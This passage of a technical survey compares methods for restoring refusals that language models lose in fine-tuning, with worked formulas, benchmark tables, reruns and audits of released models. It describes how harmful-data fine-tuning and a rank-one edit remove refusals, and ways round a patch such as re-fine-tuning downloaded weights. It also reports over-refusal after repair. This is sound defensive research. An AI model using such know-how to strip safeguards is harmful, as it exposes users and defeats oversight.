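Most of the repairs described so far have a strength setting that the user tunes for a particular model and task. Tuning it for every model is impractical for a company that fine-tunes models for many customers. Each customer chooses the data and the number of passes through it, so some models lose most of their refusals and others lose almost none. A single strength will be too weak for some models and too strong for others.

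In RESTA's notation, a model with damage λ and a repair of strength γ keeps a shift of −(λ − γ)s along the safety vector s. Suppose λ is 0.2 for a lightly damaged model and 1.5 for a badly damaged one. At γ = 0.5, the first model overshoots by 0.3s, while the second keeps an unsafe shift of −1.0s. Raising γ to 1.5 repairs the second model but triples the edit to the first. This multiplies the harm to the first model's task by nine under the quadratic approximation.

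*TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) shows this conflict in two fine-tuned models, one trained on harmful examples and the other on dialogue summaries. Increasing RESTA's strength raised the first model's share of safe answers from 10.5 to 74.4 per cent, but lowered the second model's summary score from 50.4 to 6.3.

Safe Delta, EnchTable and CSULoRA calculate a different correction for each fine-tuned model. LSSF, the Safety Direction Adapter and TRACE apply the same correction to every model, but are designed to keep it from harming task accuracy, so that a correction that is too large does less damage.

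### Safe Delta: a limit on safety loss

*Safe Delta* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, ICML 2025) limits the loss of safety instead of setting the size of the edit in advance. It estimates how much the individual weight changes from fine-tuning weaken safety, then keeps those that help the task most, as long as their total safety loss stays within the limit. It then adds a compensation vector to offset the remaining safety loss.

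In outline, the selection step maximises

Σ uᵢ over the changes it keeps, subject to Σ cᵢ ≤ B,

where uᵢ is the value of change i to the task, cᵢ is its safety cost and B is the limit. Suppose three changes have task values of 6, 5 and 2 and safety costs of 4, 1 and 2, and the limit is 3. The best choice is to keep the second and third, with a combined value of 7. The first is the most valuable, but it exceeds the limit by itself. In a lightly damaged model where the same changes cost only 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, all three fit within the limit and the task loses nothing.

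One limit can therefore produce a large edit in one model and almost none in another. But the result depends on how accurate the estimates are. Adding up the harm from each change assumes that the changes do not interact, but two changes that are safe separately may be harmful together.

Lu and colleagues report that the method consistently preserved safety on four varied datasets without reducing the gains from benign data. Li and colleagues found it less consistent. After this repair, models trained only on harmful examples gave safe answers 12 to 44 per cent of the time.

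### EnchTable: scaling by length and overlap

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ENCHTABLE*, add a safety vector as RESTA does, but they calculate its strength from the update they are repairing. To make the vector, they too train an unsafe copy of an aligned model, but during this training they replace the model with a linear approximation around its starting weights θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀)ᵀ∇f(x; θ₀).

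In a linear model, the effects of two weight changes add up, so a vector learned this way should interfere less with a task vector. But the fine-tuned model is not linear, so some interference can remain.

The method then sets the overall strength of the safety vector s from its length and that of the task vector τ:

α = β‖τ‖/‖s‖, with β = 0.1 by default.

If τ has length 10 and s has length 2, α is 0.5 and the scaled safety vector has length 1. A task vector four times as long would get a correction four times as long.

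A second factor, e^(−I), reduces the correction in layers where the two vectors interfere. The interference score I comes from a singular value decomposition of both updates. If each update had only one direction, the formula would reduce to

I = |ab|(σ₁ + σ₂),

where a is the cosine between their output directions, b is the cosine between their input directions, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their strengths. With a = 0.5, b = 0.4 and strengths of 3 and 2, I is 1 and the layer gets 37 per cent of the correction. If the input directions are perpendicular, b is 0 and the layer gets all of it, however much the output directions overlap. This fits the earlier example of two updates that share an output direction but do not interfere.

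Wu and colleagues tested EnchTable on public models for coding, mathematics and medicine, all built on Llama-3-8B. The table shows the average percentage of unsafe answers on four sets of harmful questions. EnchTable can correct the attention layers, the feed-forward layers or both.

| Model | Fine-tuned | RESTA | EnchTable, feed-forward only | EnchTable, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 80.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 4.6 |
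| Mathematics | 47.1 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Medicine | 8.3 | 23.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an ordinary aligned model, scored 3.0 per cent. RESTA made the medical model less safe than it was before the repair. EnchTable almost eliminated the medical model's unsafe answers and hardly changed its score on medical exam questions, which went from 73.7 to 73.8 per cent. Of the three versions, the one that corrected only the feed-forward layers was the safest for every model. Wu and colleagues also tested two other model families and jailbreak prompts, but no model larger than about 8 billion parameters.

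The scaling rule is weak because the size of a weight update is a poor measure of the damage it does. Some of the public models had learned from 500,000 examples or more, so their weights had probably moved a long way. But Qi and colleagues removed most refusals with only 100 harmful examples. If such a short run moves the weights only slightly, EnchTable adds a small correction when the model needs a large one.

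### CSULoRA: shrinking instead of removing

CSULoRA adds no safety vector. It reduces the parts of a LoRA update that lie outside the alignment directions, but unlike hard projection it does not remove them completely. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues take these directions from the same alignment matrix as Safe LoRA. One projector, P_L, covers the layer's output side, and another, P_R, covers its input side. Together they split the update into four blocks:

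- P_L ΔW P_R, inside the alignment directions on both sides
- P_L ΔW (I − P_R), inside them on the output side only
- (I − P_L) ΔW P_R, inside them on the input side only
- (I − P_L) ΔW (I − P_R), outside them on both sides.

The method leaves the first block unchanged and multiplies each of the others by 1/(1 + q), where

q = E_block / (E_first + 0.05 E_total)

and E is a squared length. This factor comes from balancing two aims, staying close to the original update and keeping the less aligned blocks small. For a single number x₀, minimising ½(x − x₀)² + ½qx² gives x = x₀/(1 + q).

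For example, suppose a 2 × 2 update has rows (3, 2) and (2, 1), and the first row and column are the alignment directions. The squares of the four entries add up to 18, so the denominator of q is 9 + 0.9 = 9.9.

| Block | Original entry | Factor | New entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Output only | 2 | 0.71 | 1.42 |
| Input only | 2 | 0.71 | 1.42 |
| Neither | 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

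CSULoRA keeps 77 per cent of the update's squared length. Hard projection would keep 50 per cent if applied on both sides, leaving only the entry 3, and 72 per cent if applied on the output side, leaving the whole first row.

Soft shrinking can keep less than projection on the output side. If the rows are (1, 2) and (2, 4), most of the update lies outside the alignment directions, and CSULoRA keeps 9 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for projection on the output side and 4 per cent for projection on both sides. The factor cannot fall below 1/21 because q cannot exceed 20.

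Shrinking the blocks by different amounts can also double the rank of the update. To fit the update into an adapter of the original size, the method keeps only the update's strongest directions, which loses a little more information.

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tested CSULoRA on the same two models they had used to test Safe LoRA, both fine-tuned to follow precise instructions. The table gives percentages. The task score is the average of four IFEval measures, and attack success is the share of AdvBench requests that the model did not refuse.

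| Model | Task: aligned | Task: LoRA | Task: CSULoRA | Attack success: aligned | Attack success: LoRA | Attack success: CSULoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.57 | 82.96 | 79.20 | 2.69 | 60.58 | 1.73 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.50 | 84.42 | 85.78 | 2.50 | 48.85 | 1.35 |

The repair undid all of the safety loss in both models, and they scored slightly safer than the aligned models, by five and six answers out of 520. Gemma kept all of its task gain and improved slightly further, but Llama kept only 60 per cent of its gain.

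These results cover two small models and one random seed, and refusals were identified by matching a list of phrases. The rule also depends only on the relative sizes of an update's entries. Doubling every entry in a layer's update leaves the factors the same, so the layer keeps the same share of each block.

### LSSF: filtering the safety vector

Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) start with the same kind of safety vector as RESTA, derived from an aligned model and a copy trained on 500 harmful examples. They argue that this vector also contains changes that weaken general ability, so their method, LSSF (Low-Rank Safety Subspace Fusion), filters these out before adding the vector to the fine-tuned model.

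To build the filter, they run 128 harmful requests with safe refusals through the aligned model and record the outputs of each layer. A singular value decomposition of these outputs gives perpendicular directions uᵢ with strengths σᵢ. If U contains the strongest r directions, the repaired weights are

θ_R = θ_F + αUUᵀs.

The number of directions r varies between layers. Each direction accounts for a share pᵢ = σᵢ²/Σσⱼ² of the total squared strength and contributes −pᵢ log pᵢ to the entropy. The method keeps the fewest leading directions whose combined share of the total entropy exceeds a threshold η.

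Suppose a layer has squared strengths of 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1. Using base-2 logarithms, the directions contribute 0.5, 0.5, 0.375, 0.25 and 0.25 to an entropy of 1.875. The first two account for 53 per cent of the entropy, so η = 0.5 keeps two directions. At η = 0.8 the method keeps four, since the first three account for only 73 per cent. A rule that applied the same 0.8 threshold to squared strength would keep three, which hold 87.5 per cent of the total. Entropy gives weaker directions more influence, so the method keeps more directions in a layer that spreads its response over many of them.

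The user can also give the strongest directions extra weight. Each weighted direction appears twice in the filter, so a weight of 2.5 multiplies the correction along the strongest direction by 6.25.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training that included harmful examples. They trained the models with LoRA to sort news articles and questions by topic, and with full fine-tuning for medical dialogue. The table shows task scores and the percentage of CATQA requests that received a safe answer. Task scores are accuracy for sorting and BLEU (word overlap with a reference answer) for medical dialogue.

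| Model and task | Task: fine-tuned | Task: RESTA | Task: LSSF | Safe: fine-tuned | Safe: RESTA | Safe: LSSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, news | 91 | 92 | 92 | 19 | 92 | 93 |
| Llama, news | 86 | 69 | 85 | 12 | 72 | 100 |
| Qwen, questions | 68 | 63 | 68 | 12 | 81 | 99 |
| Llama, questions | 63 | 25 | 64 | 12 | 62 | 99 |
| Qwen, medicine | 44 | 34 | 42 | 15 | 95 | 95 |
| Llama, medicine | 44 | 18 | 42 | 12 | 97 | 99 |

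LSSF lost at most 2 points on the task in all six cases. The filter seems to account for much of LSSF's advantage over RESTA, although a different correction strength might have helped RESTA too.

In a more direct test of the filter, Zhou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse jailbreak prompts. Full fine-tuning raised its safety score on AdvBench from 87 to 98 per cent but lowered its score on a set of hard reasoning problems from 68.29 to 20.03. When they added only the part of this change that the filter kept to the original model, it scored the same 98 per cent on safety and 68.52 on reasoning.

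They conclude that the safety directions are separate from general ability, but Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful and useful prompts activate overlapping directions. The good scores do not settle the disagreement, because a filter can work well without isolating safety completely. Repeating the experiment with an equal number of random directions would show how much the choice of directions matters.

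LSSF adjusts its filter to the aligned model's layers, so with the same settings it applies exactly the same correction to a lightly damaged fine-tuned model as to a badly damaged one. Zhou and colleagues tested it on models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and list larger models as future work.

### The Safety Direction Adapter

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, avoid training altogether. They look for a safety direction in the aligned model's activations by comparing its responses to contrasting prompts. In the basic version, the direction is the difference between two averages:

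v = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts.

They turn this direction into a rank-one weight update, which users can load or remove like any LoRA adapter. A rank-one update always shifts a layer's output along one line, by an amount that depends on the input. Arditi and colleagues had used a rank-one edit to remove refusals, while this adapter is built with similar tools to strengthen them.

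The method requires access to the weights, the aligned model that the fine-tuned one came from, and a set of contrasting prompts, but not the fine-tuning data. Users extract the direction once and can reuse the adapter on every model derived from the same aligned model. Han and Takahashi compared six ways of forming the direction, some of which also use general knowledge questions and harmless requests that models tend to refuse.

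Across eight models related to Llama-3.2-1B, the adapter raised the average safety score by about 8.5 points, more than the 4.9 points lost in fine-tuning. On Qwen models, safety gains came with a sharper trade-off against needless refusals and general ability. A reusable correction can therefore overshoot, and its side effects depend on the model family.

Han and Takahashi used about 60 per cent of the prompts in each benchmark to find directions and tested on the rest, so the test prompts resemble those used to build the adapter. They ran most of their experiments on models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, and smaller trials on models with 8 and 27 billion. They do not claim that the adapter resists attackers who adapt to it or can see the weights, and they warn that publishing a safety direction could also help people weaken refusals.

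### How TRACE learns its patch

TRACE also reuses one correction, but learns it by training on many damaged models. Li and colleagues designed it for services that fine-tune models on customers' data and keep the weights private. The correction is a rank-64 LoRA adapter on the attention and feed-forward layers, and it starts at zero.

Training alternates between two steps. The first simulates a customer's fine-tuning by training a copy of the aligned model a little further on a mixture of harmful and ordinary examples. The second freezes this copy, attaches the patch and trains only the patch, using harmful requests with refusals and ordinary tasks with normal answers. The copy becomes more damaged with each round, so the patch has to keep working as the damage grows. In simplified form, the aim is to find a patch φ that minimises

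Σₜ [L_refusal(θₜ + φ) + L_task(θₜ + φ)],

where θₜ is the damaged copy after round t. TRACE only approximates this sum, because it updates the patch on the current copy and does not return to earlier ones.

The provider does this once for each aligned model, using its own data, and then adds the same patch to every customer's model without adjusting its strength. This can work only if moving a model further than necessary does little harm. Suppose a model refuses whenever its position on some safety scale is above zero, and fine-tuning leaves three models at 0.5, −1 and −3. A patch that adds 4 moves them to 4.5, 3 and 1, so all three refuse. The large shift does no harm if ordinary answers do not depend on that scale. Training the patch on ordinary tasks should push it towards changes that leave ordinary answers alone.

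Ham, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak to Protect*, also train a refusal adapter on a deliberately weakened model, but they use a single weakened state and change the customer's fine-tuning run as well. They too found that the adapter needs ordinary examples, because training it only on refusals made the model refuse everything.

### TRACE's results

Li and colleagues tested the patch on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B after full fine-tuning. Some simulated customers fine-tuned on 100, 500 or 1,000 harmful examples, while others mixed 500 harmful examples with an ordinary task. The table shows the percentage of safe answers to harmful requests from StrongReject, a benchmark not used to train the patch, and the change in task score in percentage points.

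| Customer's data | Llama safe: before | Llama safe: after | Llama task change | Qwen safe: before | Qwen safe: after | Qwen task change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful | 18 | 100 | – | 3 | 100 | – |
| 500 harmful | 10 | 100 | – | 5 | 100 | – |
| 1,000 harmful | 11 | 100 | – | 2 | 100 | – |
| Summaries and harmful | 11 | 100 | −0.6 | 2 | 98 | −0.1 |
| Database queries and harmful | 20 | 98 | +1.0 | 4 | 94 | +0.8 |
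| GSM8K and harmful | 12 | 100 | −0.1 | 1 | 100 | −1.7 |

Safety was at least 94 per cent in every case, and the task score stayed within 1.7 points of the unrepaired model's. For customers who used only ordinary data, the task score changed by at most 0.5 points. The patch also kept safety at 98.7 per cent or higher when customers trained for longer, in tests of 5 to 30 passes through the data.

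TRACE takes 1,245 seconds (about 21 minutes) to prepare its patch and 0.41 seconds to add it to each model, excluding the time to load and save the weights. RESTA needs only 140 seconds of preparation but 6.7 seconds per model, so TRACE takes less total time after about 176 models.

Li and colleagues also used their patch in RESTA in place of its usual safety vector. This raised safety from 74.4 to 97.8 per cent on the first of the two models described at the start of this section, and raised the summary score from 6.3 to 46.3 on the second. RESTA added the patch in the same way as its usual vector, so the improvement came from the patch.

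A second judge, GPT-5.6-Luna, confirmed that models trained only on harmful data refused at least 94 per cent of requests after repair. But it found less damage before repair. By its count, 58 per cent of answers were refusals after training on 500 harmful examples, whereas the main judges had marked no more than 10 per cent as safe. TRACE's final scores look reliable, but the improvement may be smaller than the main table shows.

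### Which parts of the training matter

Each ablation removed one part of the training and kept the other settings the same. Safety is the percentage of safe answers, and general knowledge is the MMLU score.

| Training of the patch | Safety | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 9.58 | 68.30 |
| On the aligned model only | 15.97 | 65.93 |
| On the final damaged copy only | 9.00 | 66.35 |
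| Harmful examples only in the simulation | 2.88 | 24.73 |
| Refusals only in the patch training | 5.11 | 24.73 |
| Full TRACE | 100.00 | 67.97 |

Patches trained on a single state gave only 9 to 16 per cent safety. Li and colleagues suggest that these patches fit one state too closely and failed on models that differed from it. The patch trained on the aligned model may simply have had little to learn, because that model already refuses most harmful requests. Training on a single state may also need different settings. The result still supports using many states but does not show that every single-state method must fail.

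Without ordinary examples in either step, the repaired model repeated the same tokens and its knowledge score fell to the level of guessing. The simulation needs these examples too, possibly because a copy trained only on harmful examples loses ordinary skills, so the patch learns to correct a loss that customers' models do not have.

### What TRACE leaves untested

The main safety results cover only customers whose data included harmful examples. For customers with purely ordinary data, Li and colleagues report task scores but not safety scores. The patch would probably work for these customers too, because the damage should be milder, but they are also the customers for whom a fixed patch is most likely to overcorrect.

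The task scores also show only that the patch barely changed accuracy, not that it preserved a gain from fine-tuning. Llama solved 55 per cent of the problems after training on GSM8K alone, and 54 per cent after the patch. Djuhera and colleagues measured 73.80 per cent for the same aligned model before any fine-tuning. The two teams may have used different prompts, but fine-tuning may well have made the model worse at mathematics, which Li and colleagues suggest it can do.

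Every refusal used to train the patch was the same sentence, "Sorry, I cannot assist with that request." This gives the patch a clear and consistent target, but it does not teach the model to explain a refusal, offer a safer alternative or answer the acceptable part of a mixed request. Li and colleagues say they aimed to restore behaviour on clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests, and they leave borderline cases, including needless refusals, to later work.

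Both test models have 8 or 9 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether a patch of the same rank would be enough for a much larger model. The tests of longer training varied the number of passes over the training data but not the learning rate, which customers can often set as well.

A customer could also submit many fine-tuning jobs and look for a model that the patch fails to repair. Li and colleagues consider this attack too expensive to be practical and did not test it. They also assume that customers never receive the weights. Anyone who could download a repaired model could fine-tune it again and would have no reason to add the patch afterwards.

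## 2026: Tests by other teams and audits of released models

Most of the results so far come from the people who invented each repair, who also chose the models, data and settings. In 2026 other teams reran several of the repairs, and two audits measured the safety of fine-tuned models that developers had already released. The reruns' results often differ from those in the original papers and from one another. For example, RESTA lowered accuracy by almost nothing in one rerun, but in another it lowered accuracy by more than fine-tuning had raised it.

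### TRACE's tests of four older repairs

Li and colleagues compared their own method, TRACE, with RESTA, EnchTable, Safe LoRA and Safe Delta on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B. They fine-tuned all the weights for five passes through the data and used one default setting for each repair, with 1 for RESTA, EnchTable and Safe Delta, and a threshold of 0.35 for Safe LoRA. The table covers the Llama models whose training data combined an ordinary task with 500 harmful examples. "Safe" is the percentage of safe answers to harmful requests, and "score" is the task score as a percentage.

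| Repair | Summaries: safe | Summaries: score | Database queries: safe | Database queries: score | GSM8K: safe | GSM8K: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 47 | 20 | 76 | 12 | 40 |
| RESTA | 13 | 48 | 21 | 76 | 21 | 43 |
| EnchTable | 14 | 48 | 21 | 77 | 22 | 43 |
| Safe LoRA | 83 | 8 | 93 | 49 | 92 | 33 |
| Safe Delta | 98 | 37 | 98 | 69 | 98 | 2 |

RESTA and EnchTable changed the task scores by no more than 3 points, but at least 78 per cent of the answers to harmful requests were still unsafe. The results varied more on Qwen. After training on GSM8K and harmful examples, 50 per cent of the answers were safe with RESTA, but after training on database queries and harmful examples, only 4 per cent were safe, the same as without repair.

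The amount of harmful training may explain part of this, because a correction that is large enough after 100 examples may be too small after 1,000. When Llama had been trained on 100 examples, all of them harmful, RESTA raised the share of safe answers from 18 to 99 per cent. After 500 harmful examples it raised the share only from 10 to 15 per cent, and after 1,000 the share fell from 11 to 8 per cent. However, the three sets of examples came from different collections, and on Qwen RESTA reached only 10 per cent even after the smallest set.

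Safe LoRA and Safe Delta had the opposite problem. Safe Delta made 98 per cent of answers safe in the Llama model trained on GSM8K and harmful examples, but accuracy fell from 40 to 2 per cent. Li and colleagues suggest that mixed data changes the weights more than harmful data alone, so Safe Delta suppresses more of the update. This explanation fits their tests on Qwen with 100 harmful examples and no ordinary task, where Safe Delta's share of safe answers rose from 44 to 83 per cent with longer training.

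An accuracy of 2 per cent may reflect the setting more than the method. A developer seeing it would weaken the repair and test again. Li and colleagues say they chose each setting for a favourable balance, but each had to work for every model, as it would in the hosted service for which they designed TRACE. Safe LoRA's threshold of 0.35 was also the value that Hsu and colleagues had picked for Llama-2 with LoRA, not for full fine-tuning. Li and colleagues were also comparing these methods with their own, which gave them less reason to tune the rivals carefully.

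The experiment described earlier varied the repair strengths. Raising RESTA's strength brought the model trained on harmful examples to 74.4 per cent safety but cut the summary model's score to 6.3. This is a good guide for a provider that must use the same strength for every customer, but a developer repairing one model can use only as much strength as that model needs.

Li and colleagues extended each series until safety or accuracy reached an extreme, so intermediate settings are more useful than the endpoints for judging a method. One Safe LoRA setting made about 60 per cent of the first model's answers safe but lowered the second model's summary score from about 50 to about 38, which is a substantial loss for a partial repair but far from a collapse.

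### When fine-tuning makes the model worse at its task

The GSM8K results make the older repairs look better than they should. The next table shows the percentage accuracy of models trained on GSM8K alone and on GSM8K mixed with harmful examples.

| Repair | Llama, GSM8K only | Llama, mixed | Qwen, GSM8K only | Qwen, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 40 | 42 | 59 |
| RESTA | 58 | 43 | 44 | 63 |
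| EnchTable | 58 | 43 | 44 | 64 |
| Safe LoRA | 39 | 33 | 66 | 67 |
| Safe Delta | 71 | 2 | 20 | 78 |

Accuracy rose after the repair in 12 of the 16 repaired cases. In its two best cases, Safe Delta raised accuracy by 16 points for Llama and 19 for Qwen. None of these repairs is designed to teach mathematics. Li and colleagues suggest that merging helped the models partly recover skills that fine-tuning had damaged.

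If the aligned Llama model would score the same 73.8 per cent here as in Djuhera and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on GSM8K lowered its score by about 19 points and Safe Delta restored 16 of them. The best choice would then have been to discard the fine-tuned model and use the aligned one, which was probably safer as well as better at mathematics.

In this situation a repair can appear to be free, or even to improve the model, because moving back towards the aligned weights helps both safety and accuracy. There is no trade-off to test. The share of the gain kept also stops making sense. For Safe Delta it would be

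(71 − 73.8) / (55 − 73.8) = 15 per cent,

while the unrepaired model, which is 16 points less accurate, would score 100 per cent. Because the "gain" is negative, the ratio measures how much of the loss remains. Any study that reports only the scores before and after repair can hide this problem, so the aligned model's score has to appear beside them.

This problem is especially likely with strong recent models, which can already solve most school mathematics problems and so have little to gain from a small training set. In Djuhera and colleagues' experiments, training on GSM8K did improve the accuracy of Llama-2 and Qwen-2, so the problem does not undermine SafeMERGE's results on those models.

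Differences in answer format can also create false gains and losses in measured accuracy. Vishnubhotla and colleagues noticed slight format differences between their models and warn that their accuracy scores may be too low as a result. If fine-tuning changes how a model writes its final answer, a repair could raise the score by restoring the expected format without restoring any skill.

*Lost in Refusal* (2026), a study of multilingual fine-tuning, tests whether a model that has become worse at its own task refuses less simply because training has damaged it in general. The model's task score fell from 6.32 to 5.89 after instruction training. In one run, the rate of unsafe answers in Korean rose by 14.1 points. Two random changes of the same size, spread across the model in the same way, had little effect: one raised the rate by 0.3 points and the other lowered it by 0.3. The size of the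 change therefore does not explain the loss of safety. The loss also appeared when training worked as intended. Fine-tuning on news summaries improved the summary score by 8.2 points, but the rate of unsafe answers in Korean still rose by 4.5 points.

One of these experiments kept only a quarter of the update, which amounts to a plain merge with the aligned model. Averaged over three seeds, the Korean rate was still 4.0 points higher than before fine-tuning. Under the quadratic approximation, it should have risen by only a sixteenth of the 14.1 points seen with the full update, or 0.9 points. Merging may therefore leave more of the harm than predicted, but the comparison is rough because the 14.1 points come from a single seed.

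### SafeTune's comparisons

In September 2026, Seth and colleagues at the company Lexsi Labs released SafeTune, a software library for measuring and repairing lost refusals. They used it to fine-tune four aligned models on up to five kinds of ordinary data, 16 combinations in all. Each run was a single pass with LoRA. The table gives each aligned model's average refusal rate (per cent) over seven sets of harmful prompts and the change after fine-tuning (percentage points).

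| Model | Aligned | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3 | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1 | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1 | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5 | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

Fine-tuning on mathematics reduced safety by between 0 and 5.6 points, while general instructions reduced it by between 26 and 44. Cao and colleagues had found the same pattern in most of their models. This is a problem for research on repair, which often relies on GSM8K, because a method that repairs the mild damage from mathematics may not repair the greater damage from general instructions. Code hardly affected Qwen but removed most of the smaller Llama's refusals, so a developer can't infer the damage from the type of data alone.

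Seth and colleagues then compared three defences on four of the damaged models. Task arithmetic, the only post-hoc repair of the three, adds a safety vector to the finished weights. SafeGrad repeats the fine-tuning with a constraint that protects safety. NPO (negative preference optimisation) trains the finished model further to make harmful answers less likely. All figures are average refusal rates in per cent.

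| Model and data | Aligned | Fine-tuned | Task arithmetic | SafeGrad | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 80.3 | 77.5 | 96.7 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, legal | 80.3 | 51.9 | 72.8 | 93.6 | 82.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3 | 51.1 | 71.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1 | 13.6 | 68.0 | 89.0 | 99.1 |

Task arithmetic gave the highest refusal rate after fine-tuning on mathematics, which had done little damage to safety. In the other three cases it undid 74, 69 and 84 per cent of the safety loss, and both kinds of training did better. Task arithmetic takes seconds and may therefore be enough for light damage, but heavy damage may justify the hours that further training takes.

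However, a higher refusal rate is not always an improvement. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the model repaired with task arithmetic refused 16 points more often than the aligned model. The comparison does not include refusal rates on harmless requests, so some of the highest scores may reflect excessive caution.

Repair did not always lower accuracy. On Llama-3.1-8B, SafeGrad and Safe LoRA each raised GSM8K accuracy 8.9 points above the unrepaired model's. Here too, fine-tuning may have lowered accuracy in the first place. By contrast, SCRUB, a method for making models forget, reduced GSM8K accuracy to zero.

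Every figure comes from a single run with the same random seed. The refusal rates of the three best weight repairs were within 0.3 points of one another across eight combinations of model and data, and Seth and colleagues decline to rank them. Lexsi Labs also has a commercial interest, since it sells licences for business use of the library and benefits if developers believe their models need auditing. But it did not invent SafeMERGE, RESTA or Safe LoRA, so it has less reason than their inventors to favour one of them.

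### A clinical assistant and a credit adviser

Seth and colleagues also tested repairs on a clinical assistant, which they made by training Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 patient-doctor conversations. They tuned each repair separately. The HarmBench and AdvBench figures are refusal rates, and the MedMCQA figures are accuracy on medical exam questions, all in percent.

| Version | HarmBench | AdvBench | MedMCQA |
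|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 87.0 | 96.0 | 52.5 |
| Fine-tuned | 57.5 | 81.5 | 50.6 |
| Task arithmetic, strength 0.2 | 72.0 | 86.5 | 50.0 |
| RESTA, strength 0.3 | 60.0 | 76.5 | 46.5 |
| SafeMERGE, threshold 0.95 | 72.0 | 92.0 | 53.1 |

SafeMERGE had the best overall result. It raised HarmBench refusals from 57.5 to 72.0 per cent and MedMCQA accuracy from 50.6 to 53.1 per cent. It reversed about half of the safety loss on HarmBench and 72 per cent of the loss on AdvBench. The repair took 4.3 seconds. The result is useful support for SafeMERGE because the team had not developed the method and tested it on a kind of data that Djuhera and colleagues had not used.

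The case is weaker evidence that SafeMERGE preserves a gain from fine-tuning, because fine-tuning slightly lowered accuracy on MedMCQA from the aligned model's 52.5 per cent. It seems to have done the same on GSM8K in Li and colleagues' tests. Training on conversations presumably improved how the model talks to patients, but exam scores don't show whether the repair kept that improvement.

SafeMERGE's lead over task arithmetic is also uncertain. The two methods tied on HarmBench, and SafeMERGE led by 5.5 points on AdvBench. The refusal rates are all multiples of half a point, so each set may have had 200 prompts, which would give that lead a margin of about ±6 points. The merge used a threshold of 0.95, whereas Djuhera and colleagues had used values of about 0.7. A threshold so close to 1 may select most layers, which would make the merge hardly selective. SafeTune's example code for the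 method also uses a reference model trained on general human preferences, but Djuhera and colleagues trained an adapter on safe answers to harmful requests.

In a separate run, applying task arithmetic to the clinical model at full strength reduced refusals to 13.5 per cent and MedMCQA accuracy to 20.7 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. The same kind of repair had helped at a strength of 0.2. Under the quadratic approximation, damage to the task is 25 times greater at full strength than at 0.2, and an edit that large can break the model so badly that it also stops refusing.

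Seth and colleagues read the model's responses to 18 test requests and found that recovery was incomplete and uneven even with the calibrated repairs. When asked about taking controlled drugs from a hospital cabinet without leaving a record, the unrepaired model had repeated a stock sentence about regulations, while the repaired model refused clearly.

Their second case shows that a repair can restore general refusals but barely reduce the harm that matters most in a particular job. They trained a credit-risk adviser on 1,035 loan decisions. Training lowered general refusals only from 91.5 to 87.5 per cent, and repairing the weights raised them to 93.5. But on prompts that invited unlawful discrimination in lending, training raised the share of responses that justified a decision by traits such as sex or religion from 66.7 to 95.8 per cent, and the repair lowered it only to 91.7. These percentages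 are consistent with a set of 24 prompts, so the repair probably corrected only one response. The original aligned model had refused only 8.3 per cent of these prompts, so there was little relevant safety for the repair to restore.

### Audits of released models

The researchers in all these tests damaged the models themselves. In *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026) looked instead at models in actual use. Their sample of 100 models includes widely deployed medical and legal models, controlled adaptations of open models, and the original models these were built from. The team tested them on general safety benchmarks and on benchmarks specific to medicine and law.

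Fine-tuning on harmless data caused large changes in safety, but the benchmarks often gave conflicting results, with many models improving on some and getting worse on others. Whether a developer concludes that a medical model needs repair could therefore depend on which benchmark they ran. Khan and colleagues argue that testing the original model is not enough and that the fine-tuned model needs its own tests in the setting where people will use it.

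Han and Takahashi took their sample from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. They began with small models that many developers had adapted, and found about 2,700 adaptations of four such models. They cut these to about 1,300 with a keyword filter, then used a language model to score each description for whether it documented the task, training method, data and safety. From the highest scorers they picked a varied set. Their main study used 14 models, nine related to Llama-3.2-1B and five to Qwen3-1.7B, including the aligned models themselves.

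Han and Takahashi say that their sample was not random. It favours well-documented models, and they deliberately included some that developers had trained on harmful data or edited to remove refusals. The Llama group lost an average of 4.9 points on safety, and its score for resisting misuse in cyberattacks fell by 4.8 points. But the group includes the base model, which never had safety training. Without it, the two losses shrink to 3.1 and 0.6 points.

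Individual models varied widely around these averages. One Llama model was 14.2 points less safe than the aligned model, and another was 6.2 points safer. A Qwen model trained to call software functions scored 18.5 points better on safety but 29.7 points worse on needless refusals, so it had apparently become much more cautious about everything. Auditors who measured only harmful answers would have rated that model a success.

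Some of the scores are hard to believe. The Llama model edited to remove refusals lost only 1.9 points of safety, and the Qwen model trained on harmful data lost only 2.7. Either these changes had little effect on such small models, or the measure did not detect the effect. Three language models judged the answers, and all three agreed on only 22.4 per cent of them. When Han and Takahashi used one judge at a time, the apparent effect of their repair on safety sometimes changed from an improvement to a loss. They also found answers that opened with a refusal but that most of the judges had marked as harmful.

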